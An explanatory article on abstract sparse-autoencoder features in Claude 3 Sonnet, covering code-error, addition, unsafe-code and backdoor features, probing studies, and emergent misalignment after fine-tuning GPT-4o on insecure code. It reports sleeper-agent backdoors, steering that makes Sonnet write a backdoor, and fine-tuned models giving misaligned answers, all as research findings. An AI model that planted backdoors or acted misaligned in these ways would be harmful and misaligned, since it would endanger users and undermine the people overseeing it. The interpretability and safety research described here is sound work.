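# Abstract sparse-autoencoder features across code, prose and images

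## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what makes one abstract

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts with separate meanings, called features. Some features are lexical and respond to particular words or word fragments, whatever those mean in context. Others are abstract and respond to a property shared by inputs with different words, languages or media, such as a mistake in a program, a security flaw or a person's inner conflict. Most of the evidence about abstract features goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by the company.

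### Tokens, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, the last of which produces the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Halfway up the stack, the stream is therefore the sum of everything the lower layers have put into it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found layers that write information into a small part of the stream for later layers to read. The numbers in the stream at one token and one depth are the model's activations at that point.

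Researchers mostly assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, gives the usual example from word vectors, where subtracting France from Paris and adding Italy gives the vector for Rome. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state the assumption more precisely in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If one concept has strength $x_1$ and direction $W_1$, and another has strength $x_2$ and direction $W_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, with a similar term added for every other concept present. Only this addition is linear, and the model may use any amount of non-linear computation to work out from the text how strongly a concept is present.

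A vector of $n$ numbers has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but a model trained on much of the internet needs to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. These directions overlap slightly, so a concept that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

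Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had only two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not establish how much of the result applies to real language models.

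Superposition also seemed to explain why networks are hard to read one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single computing unit inside a layer, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a layer holds more concepts than neurons, some of this mixing is unavoidable, and it makes more sense to look for directions. Bricken and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, learning as many as 131,072 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the same method to a model that people were using.

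Recent work disputes that explanation of the jumbled neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that architectural faults and weak tools account for the best-known cases. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the early model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units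 as autoencoder features. Hindustan Times also quotes a sceptic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who doubts that describing neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture.

If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders lose part of their original justification, but experiments can still check directly what their features respond to. The features are also not just individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of their features with every neuron in the layers below, and for 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Anthropic was still developing the method two years later, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a variant that averages over turns of a conversation.

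### How the autoencoder works

The network that Templeton and colleagues trained has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. Its input is the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token, a list of $D$ numbers, which they first rescale so that its squared length averages $D$. The encoder computes an activation for each of $F$ features, where $F$ is larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

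The product $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ measures how well the vector matches the pattern learned for feature $i$. The bias $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the threshold, and the ReLU function turns any negative result into zero, so that a feature can be completely off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

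Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the residual stream, fixed once training is over, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector added every time. The full set of features that one autoencoder has learned is its dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} n_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

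The factor $n_i$ is the length of feature $i$'s decoder direction. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is an L1 penalty on feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, which is meaningful only given their rescaling of $\mathbf{x}$. Without the factor $n_i$, the network could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction long. For the same reason, they report a feature's activation as $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ times $n_i$. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations at each token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this "TopK" version as a common architecture in recent work.

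In a small invented example of the arithmetic, the residual stream has three numbers, the dictionary has five features, all biases are zero, and each encoder pattern equals its feature's direction. The vector at some token is $\mathbf{x} = (3, -3, -4)$.

| Feature | Direction | Match with $\mathbf{x}$ | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −3 | 0 |
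| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 5 |

Two of the five features are on. The decoder adds three times direction 1 to five times direction 5, which gives $(3, 0, 0) + (0, -3, -4) = (3, -3, -4)$, exactly the original vector. If feature 1 stood for Python code and feature 5 for a mistake, a researcher could read the token as a mistake in Python code, which would not be apparent from the three raw numbers.

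The L1 penalty matters because other combinations of features give the same vector. Feature 1 at strength 4, feature 4 at strength 1 and feature 5 at strength 5 would also add up to $(3, -3, -4)$, but their activations total 10 instead of 8, so training favours the combination with the lower total. Interference can also make the encoder miss a feature. Suppose feature 2 is present at strength 1 alongside feature 5 at strength 5. The vector is then $(0, -2, -4)$, and the encoder gives feature 5 an activation of 4.4 and feature 2 an activation of zero.

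A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct vectors from a few active features at a time, without a list of concepts or labelled examples. Researchers hope the resulting features will be ones a person can name, although the loss does not measure this. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they treat the loss as a proxy because no one has a correct list of features to compare with.

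### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same model. They call a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is nominally thirty-two times the size of the smallest, but it has about twelve times as many working features. Each feature's name consists of its dictionary's name and a number. For example, 34M/31164353 is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

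All three dictionaries decompose the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Templeton and colleagues chose this location partly because the residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so training on it takes less compute. They also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features, so their collection cannot show how common such features are in the model as a whole. The dictionaries were trained on text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data, with no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses as an assistant.

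On average, fewer than 300 features are active at a token, which is less than one in a hundred thousand of the features in the 34M dictionary. The reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to 35% is therefore left out, and a property that appears only in that remainder will have no feature.

A dictionary can lack features even for plain facts the model can state. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. Rarity explains much of this. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text nearly always have a feature, while those that hardly appear do not. They estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion live features before it has one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries also replace broad features with several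 narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The model can still represent something that has no feature of its own, because several features can identify it jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Failing to find a feature for lying, say, would therefore be weak evidence about what the model represents.

### Finding one feature among millions

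Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers start from a concept and look for features that respond to it. The simplest way is to give the model one prompt about the concept and list the features most active on a chosen token. Templeton and colleagues did this for the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The top five features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five were active on the same token, so researchers could not tell from this prompt alone which of these a given feature responds to.

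To narrow down the candidate features, Templeton and colleagues wrote several prompts that shared a concept and kept only the features active on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which lacked the concept, and removed any feature active on those. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the prompts, such as a range of stories about AIs that pretend to be good. Negative prompts were essential for pictures, because some features respond to almost any image. When they tested a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed the features also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift, the top remaining feature was the one for the bridge, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. To find one feature, for insecure code, they fitted a linear classifier on a small set of safe and vulnerable programs to see which features distinguished the two.

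This kind of filter rules out only the confusions that the negative prompts cover. If every prompt about secrecy contains the word "secret" and no negative prompt does, a feature for the word passes as easily as a feature for the idea. Templeton and colleagues mostly used a handful of prompts on each side, and sets that small produce only candidates that still need testing.

A language model usually writes the label that researchers see beside each feature. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show the labelling model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the strong ones have in common. To check the label, they have a model mark new texts for the concept and measure how well the marks agree with the feature's real activations. Researchers also look at the top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset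 on which the feature is strongest. These can make a feature look more specific than it is. For example, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on other monuments and similar bridges.

### Four kinds of breadth

Calling a feature abstract can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for the rest.

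A feature may respond to the same subject in different languages. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. It had the highest average activation of all features every time. The feature therefore doesn't depend on the English words, though it could still represent only a list of the bridge's names in different languages. Features generalized less well across programming languages. Those chosen for their response to Python carried over in part to Java, a related language, but not to the more distant Haskell. At the time, the researchers had found one concrete example that spanned many programming languages, the code-error feature.

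Even within a single language, a feature can respond to different wordings of the same idea. In the 1M dictionary, one feature responds to the word "alone", whether in a song lyric or a remark about a corridor. Another responds to a wish to be alone. Its top examples include people who need space to think, need some time to themselves, or tell someone to go away, and several of these don't contain the word "alone". Both features were active when Sonnet read a sentence in which a man called John says he wants to be alone, so someone who looked only at that sentence could easily have confused the two.

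Some features respond both to instances of a thing and to discussion of it. Templeton and colleagues report a feature that responds both to programs with security holes and to articles about security holes, though the two may have hardly any words in common. They suggest that if a dictionary's training text includes general discussion of some danger, the resulting feature might also respond when the danger actually occurs. But such a feature is hard to use as an alarm, because its activity alone doesn't show whether a model is writing insecure code or explaining how to avoid it.

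The widest gap is between text and images. Sonnet accepts both, but the dictionaries learned from text alone, so nothing in their training encouraged a feature to respond to a photograph. Some features do anyway, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) had already described single neurons that responded to a subject in several forms, in OpenAI's vision system CLIP. In OpenAI's best-known example, one neuron responded to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of the character and the written word "spider", all presented as images.

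A feature can meet some of these four criteria without meeting the others. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activates on text in different human languages and on pictures, but it concerns one particular object, and few people would call a bridge an abstract idea. The feature for wanting to be alone is more abstract in the everyday sense, but its published examples are all text, so they don't show whether a photograph of someone shutting a door would activate it.

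## What the code-error feature fires on and what it ignores

Code is a good place to test whether a feature is abstract, because people can usually agree on whether a line is wrong, whatever programming language it is in. Templeton and colleagues therefore looked in code for features that reflect a deeper understanding. Their main example, which they call the code-error feature, is feature 1M/1013764 from the smallest of their three dictionaries. They tested it on short inputs, each of which rules out a simpler explanation of what it responds to.

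### From a misspelled variable to division by zero

The first input was a Python session. It defines a function that should add two numbers called `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`. No variable called `rihgt` exists, so the function will fail when called. The feature was active almost continuously over the misspelled name. In a model like Sonnet, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. No error message had appeared by then, so the feature was responding to the mistake itself rather than to a report of it.

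Given this result alone, the feature might have been specific to Python, or it might have fired on any misspelling, or even just on the letters "rihgt".

Templeton and colleagues next put the same bug into C and Scheme. C declares the type of every variable and puts braces around blocks, while Scheme puts the operator first, as in `(+ left rihgt)`. The feature was active on both, so it is not specific to Python. But all three programs contained the same misspelling, so it could still have been a feature for typos or for that string.

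The third test used the misspelling in English prose. A user asks for help simplifying directions that say to turn left, walk two blocks, turn "rihgt" and walk three more. The feature was not active. The request contains both "left" and "rihgt", as the programs do, so those words alone are not enough to activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues show only this prompt but report the same result for English typos in general.

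The code-error feature could still have been a feature for typos in code, so researchers tested it on two pieces of Python with no misspellings. One was the expression `1 / 0`, and the other was a function that prints a message a given number of times, called with −1. The feature was active on both. Python doesn't report an error in the second case, because a loop set to run −1 times doesn't run, and the function prints nothing. The feature therefore seems to also fire on code that makes no sense as a request, even if the code would not crash.

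Templeton and colleagues do not report testing a version of the program in which `right` is also misspelled as `rihgt` in the function's first line, so that the two names match and the program works. This test would help distinguish a feature for errors, which should not fire on the working program, from a feature for odd-looking variable names, which should. The division-by-zero example already makes it unlikely that odd-looking names fully explain when the feature fires.

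### Code that fails on purpose

Templeton and colleagues also looked through texts from their dataset on which the feature was active, and found these kinds of error:

- writing past the end of an array
- asserting something provably false, such as `1==2`
- calling a function with a string where it needs an integer
- dividing by zero
- adding a string to an integer
- writing to a null pointer, an address that points to nothing
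- exiting with a nonzero code, which is how a program signals that it has failed

Some of the strongest examples contain names that describe the failure. The snippets that Templeton and colleagues published include a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, a C++ call to `hahahaICrash()` and an attempt to import `notAValidPythonModule`. Nobody could tell from these alone whether the feature responds to errors or to words about crashing. The earlier tests help distinguish the two, because `left + rihgt` and `1 / 0` contain no such words.

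The snippets also fit the word "bug" only loosely. One has a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, which its author meant to crash, probably to demonstrate or test something. Another contains `exit 1`, which is often the correct thing for a script to do when something has gone wrong. A third has a loop that repeats until 0 equals 1, a common way to write an infinite loop. "Code in which something goes wrong" would describe the feature better than "programming mistake", since the programmer often made no mistake.

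Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. They said they had not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features represent different kinds. If the feature is inactive on a program, that is therefore no evidence that the program is correct. They did not report the feature's specificity, meaning how often an error is present when the feature is active. They measured specificity for four simpler features, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and noted that more abstract features are harder to score.

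*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, objects that the code-error feature is active on many things that are not code errors, so a system that shut an AI down whenever the feature was active would give too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. The post's numbers come from the bridge feature. It estimates from a published graph that fewer than a tenth of that feature's activations are strong enough to fit the label. Applying this estimate to the code-error feature is a reasonable guess, but the post contains no measurement of it. One reply to the post cites a steering experiment in which Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a strongly negative value, and Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug.

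### Syntax features

Most of the other code features respond to much more superficial properties of the text. Some respond to particular elements of syntax, and when Templeton and colleagues coloured a program according to which of these were active, the result looked like syntax highlighting. These Python features partly generalised to Java but not to Haskell. The code-error feature, by contrast, responded to Scheme, which looks about as unlike Python as Haskell does, and its dataset examples also include C++ and other languages.

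The comparison is a little unfair to the syntax features, because choosing features for their response to Python favours those specific to Python. Templeton and colleagues suspected that more abstract features would respond to more programming languages, but their only example was the code-error feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used many features at once to compare programs across languages. For each program in a collection written in seven languages, it searched for the versions in the other six. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when correct matches come near the top of the list. For Java programs, matching by sparse autoencoder features scored 0.480 and matching by words scored 0.485. For Python the scores were 0.485 and 0.484, and the gap stayed within 0.01 for every language. Word matching does so well because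 the translated programs keep their variable and function names. The features beat a comparison based on dense vectors in every language, but since word matching scores about as well as they do, the benchmark gives little evidence that features track what a program does.

### A feature for addition

Feature 1M/697189, from the same dictionary as the code-error feature, responds to functions that add. It is active on the name `bar` if the program defines `bar` to return `x + y`, but not if the definition returns `x * y`, so it depends on what the function does and not just on its name. It is also active at the end of the definition of any function that adds.

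A nearby plus sign might explain the results so far, but Templeton and colleagues also wrote two programs that allow a more informative comparison. Each defines a function `foo`, which adds, and a function `goo`, which multiplies. In one program, `bar` returns `foo(x, y)`, and in the other it returns `goo(x, y)`. The programs differ in a single letter and contain the same plus sign, but the feature responded to `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. To make that distinction, the model has to connect `bar` with `foo` and `foo` with addition.

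They also checked whether Sonnet uses the feature to predict a program's output. For a program involving an addition function, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's answer, and this one ranked in the top ten. They then clamped the feature, holding it at five times its highest observed activation while the model ran. The prompt asked for the output of a program in which `foo` multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally answered 2 and correctly described the multiplication. With the feature clamped, it answered 3 and explained that `foo` returns the sum of its two arguments, although the code still multiplied them.

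This is stronger evidence than a list of inputs that activate the feature, because the intervention changed both the answer and the explanation as expected from its label. But all these tests used Python, so they don't show whether the feature would respond to addition in C or to a sentence about adding up a bill. By contrast, the code-error feature was tested in several languages, but none of its tests required following a chain of function calls.

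### Looking for error features in other models

Sonnet is a proprietary model, and researchers elsewhere have mostly looked for similar features in small open models. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Google's Gemma-2-2b on about a thousand basic Python problems. Each prompt described a problem and included three test cases. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, let the model write its solution, and counted the solution as correct if it passed all three tests. They then excluded features that were active on more than 2% of general text and searched every layer for the feature whose activation differed most reliably between correct and incorrect solutions.

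In the tests on Sonnet, the code-error feature responds to a mistake already in the text. Tahimic and Cheng instead measured their features before the model had written any code, so at best those features predict that the model is about to fail.

Tahimic and Cheng's best error-predicting feature is only slightly better than guessing at telling failures from successes. It caught 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of its warnings were right. The F1 score, which combines these two figures into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng call this reliable error detection. But the model failed 70.1% of the problems, so a rule that predicted failure every time would catch every failure and be right 70.1% of the time, which also gives an F1 of about 0.82. A fairer measure is the chance that the feature is stronger before a randomly chosen failure than before a randomly chosen success.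 This was about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5.

Tahimic and Cheng also found a feature that predicts correct code, with an F1 of only 0.504. They infer that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness. The base rate explains most of the difference in F1 between the two features too. Always predicting success would score about 0.46 because successes are rarer than failures, and both features separated successes from failures about equally well. The output tokens that the error-predicting feature makes more likely were mostly forms of "none", along with unrelated words in other languages. Tahimic and Cheng take this as a sign that the feature mixes several things.

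For steering, they used a separate feature that was active more often before correct solutions. Adding its direction to the residual stream fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or about three repairs and four new failures per hundred problems. They therefore recommend steering only when a failure seems likely, but their predictor is too weak to pick those cases well. When they altered the model so that it could no longer write this direction into the residual stream, 83.6% of the correct solutions broke, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated control feature. The model then often produced comments or nothing instead of code, so the feature may well have more to do with producing code than with getting it right.

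In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) came closer to the original question by giving their models code that already contained a bug. They ran buggy and repaired versions of Java functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they averaged the size of the difference in activation between the two versions. They then fed the features with the largest differences into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

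| Dataset | Pairs of functions | Source of the bugs | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | recent changes to open-source projects | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 17 open-source projects | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval | 162 | inserted artificially | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" would score 0.67, and the result on HumanEval is no better than that. The highest score comes from the smallest dataset, where the test set was a fifth of the functions, about 36. Melo and colleagues report that their classifiers generally beat larger networks trained specifically for the task, but usually performed worse when moved from one dataset to another.

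Even the good scores aren't evidence of a single feature for bugs, because the classifier uses many features together. The selection also ignores the direction of the difference, so a feature can qualify by rising in some buggy functions and falling in others. One of the two features that Melo and colleagues illustrate responds to tokens in a condition that chooses between kinds of quotation mark. It comes from Gemma's first layer, which is too early for the model to have computed much about what a function does. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics, partly because other researchers have found interpretable-looking features even in models with random weights.

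### Errors in code, arithmetic and prose

No published study appears to have tested a single sparse autoencoder feature on errors in code, arithmetic and prose together. The nearest evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's activations. A probe can use the whole activation vector, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any single feature represents it.

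For code, a probe did better than the feature that Tahimic and Cheng found. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict whether the model Qwen3-4B would solve a programming problem, again before it had written anything. After correcting for prompt length, the probe ranked a success above a failure 84.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for prompt length alone. The model and the problems differ from those in the Gemma study, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from using a probe.

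Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on three-digit sums and detected the model's mistakes with over 90% accuracy. The probes also worked on addition-only school word problems, where the sums appear inside a written chain of reasoning. An error signal can therefore carry over from bare sums to sums in text, at least when the kind of error stays the same.

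Such signals transfer much less well between different kinds of task. *No Answer Needed* (2025) learned a direction that predicts whether a model will answer factual questions correctly. It also worked on questions about cities and notable people, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stayed near chance however much training data it had. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on questions about common misconceptions and tested them on four other datasets. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 on three of these (0.5 is chance) and from 0.18 to 0.47 on the fourth. A new probe trained on the fourth dataset reached 0.99, so the model did encode correctness there, but along a direction almost at right angles to the original.

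In *The Confidence Manifold*, by contrast, training on several datasets at once improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models tested, by up to 42 percentage points. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes a similar division in earlier research, with one study finding a direction for truth that generalizes across factual subjects and another finding that probes fail to transfer between very different tasks. Joint training may find something the tasks share, or it may just produce a compromise between several directions. These experiments tested correct and incorrect answers, not faulty programs.

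The way models detect errors also gives a reason to expect separate features. *The Validation Gap* (2025) traced how several models notice arithmetic errors in worked solutions. It found an important role for certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, which compare the result of the calculation with the number in the final answer. When both contained the same wrong number, all the models had serious difficulty detecting the error. Comparing two numbers would not reveal an undefined variable or a division by zero, so a model that catches all these errors probably needs more than one mechanism. A shared error feature could still exist if those mechanisms fed into it at a later layer.

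## Security flaws and backdoors in code, discussion and photographs

A program can run without error and still be insecure. In C, for example, a programmer who copies text has to reserve one byte more than its length, because C marks the end of the text with an extra byte. Without that byte, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory. It will often still print the right result, but an attacker may be able to exploit the overflow. Templeton and colleagues report one feature for unsafe code and another for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Both also respond to pictures, so their reported range is wider than that of the code-error feature.

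### How a classifier found the unsafe-code feature

The unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, comes from the same dictionary as the code-error feature. Templeton and colleagues found it using secure and vulnerable programs from research on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. They fitted a linear classifier that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted activations and labels a program vulnerable if the total is high enough. The features with large weights do most to separate secure programs from vulnerable ones, and researchers can inspect them individually.

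Such a search can turn up chance matches, because the dictionary has about a million features and the dataset was small. Suppose there were ten programs of each kind and every feature were active on a random ten of the twenty. A given feature would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of being active on exactly the ten vulnerable programs, so about five of the million features would match by luck. The real risk is smaller because most features are inactive on most code, but it is not zero.

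The feature's responses outside that dataset are therefore more informative. As mentioned earlier, it responds to articles about security holes as well as to insecure programs. Templeton and colleagues also found it active on images of people bypassing security measures. They had searched using only code, so the search did not favour features that also respond to articles or pictures.

The pictures also suggest that "unsafe code" is too narrow a label, since someone can get past a security measure without writing code. The feature might represent weak security in general or the act of getting around a safeguard. A photograph of an open safe with nobody near it would help distinguish these, since it shows a weakness but no one exploiting it. Templeton and colleagues do not report such a test.

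### Hidden cameras and other concealed devices

The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, comes from the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues describe it as active on discussion of backdoors, and they also found it active on images of:

- hidden cameras
- hidden audio recorders
- advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types
- jewellery with a concealed USB drive

These resemble backdoors, though none is one in the programmer's sense. A necklace with a USB drive inside, for example, looks ordinary but has a concealed function, like a program with a backdoor that secretly lets someone in. If the feature responds to that resemblance, a better label might be "something hidden that gives secret access".

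The backdoor feature's response to these pictures may have a simpler explanation. Templeton and colleagues' published list of safety-related features includes one for spying on someone without their knowledge and another for things that seem harmless but are dangerous underneath. Either could reasonably respond to a hidden camera, and the researchers do not report whether either responded more strongly than the backdoor feature to the same pictures. Advertisements also tend to contain writing, so the backdoor feature may have responded to the word "keylogger" rather than to the device, though writing is less likely to explain its response to the jewellery.

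The main weakness of the image evidence for both features is that Templeton and colleagues picked the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than sampling them at random. The examples show that the features can respond to such pictures, but not how often they do, or how often they respond to a plain necklace or a security camera in full view.

### A separate feature for the word "vulnerability"

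The dictionary that contains the unsafe-code feature also contains feature 1M/598678, which Templeton and colleagues label as the word "vulnerability" in the context of security. If the label is accurate, the feature is close to lexical but depends on the word's sense as well as its spelling, so it should not activate when a novel mentions a character's emotional vulnerability. A Claude model wrote most of the labels in the list, and the list includes no test of this one.

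The two features resemble the pair for the word "alone" and the wish to be alone. An article about a software vulnerability would probably activate both, but a flawed program in which the word never occurs should activate only the unsafe-code feature. The reported evidence for the three features differs a good deal:

| Feature | Code | Discussion | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code, 1M/570621 | active on vulnerable programs | active on discussion of vulnerabilities | people bypassing security measures |
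| Backdoor, 34M/1385669 | clamping it makes Sonnet write a backdoor | active on discussion of backdoors | hidden cameras and recorders, keylogger advertisements, USB jewellery |
| "Vulnerability", 1M/598678 | none reported | active on the word in security contexts | none reported |

Only the unsafe-code feature has reported activations in all three columns. The code entry for the backdoor feature describes what the model writes when researchers force the feature on, which is different from recognising a backdoor in someone else's program.

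### From discussion to real cases

Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can serve as a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. This would require features to remain meaningful on inputs unlike those the dictionary learned from. They find the unsafe-code feature somewhat encouraging. Features that generalize from discussion to real cases would be most useful for dangers that people have written about at length but rarely seen, such as an AI system trying to seize power. Templeton and colleagues call these observations very preliminary.

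The unsafe-code feature is weak evidence for this hope. The dictionary's training text included code, and much public code has security flaws, so the dictionary could have learned the feature directly from flawed programs, without articles about them. The researchers found the feature by using vulnerable programs, whereas someone worried about an unprecedented danger would have only discussion of it to search with. The pictures are a stricter test in one respect, because the dictionary's training data contained no images.

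A direct test would keep real cases of a flaw out of the dictionary's training text. Researchers could choose one kind of flaw, such as the buffer overflow in the C example, and remove every program they can find with that flaw, while keeping the articles about it. They would then pick a feature using only the articles and measure it on pairs of programs that differ only in whether they reserve the extra byte. A feature that generalizes from discussion should activate more strongly on the flawed version. It should also stay inactive on correct programs that use the same risky function, since otherwise it may only be responding to the kind of code that security articles often mention.

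The experiment would need a second dictionary, trained without the articles as well, to show whether the discussion made any difference. Even then, the language model itself would have been trained on plenty of flawed code. A positive result would show that a dictionary can generalize from discussion to instances the model already represents, but not that the model would recognise a danger absent from its training data.

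### Training on insecure code changes ordinary conversation

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, provides further evidence about what code and prose share. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset had 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with a vulnerable program. The dataset came from the same sleeper-agent research as the programs used to find Sonnet's unsafe-code feature.

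The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and also reports the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

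Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training on insecure code did not produce it either when the request presented the code as educational, although the model still learned to write vulnerable programs. The apparent intention behind the flaws therefore seems to have mattered, since the flaws alone were not enough.

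### The toxic persona feature

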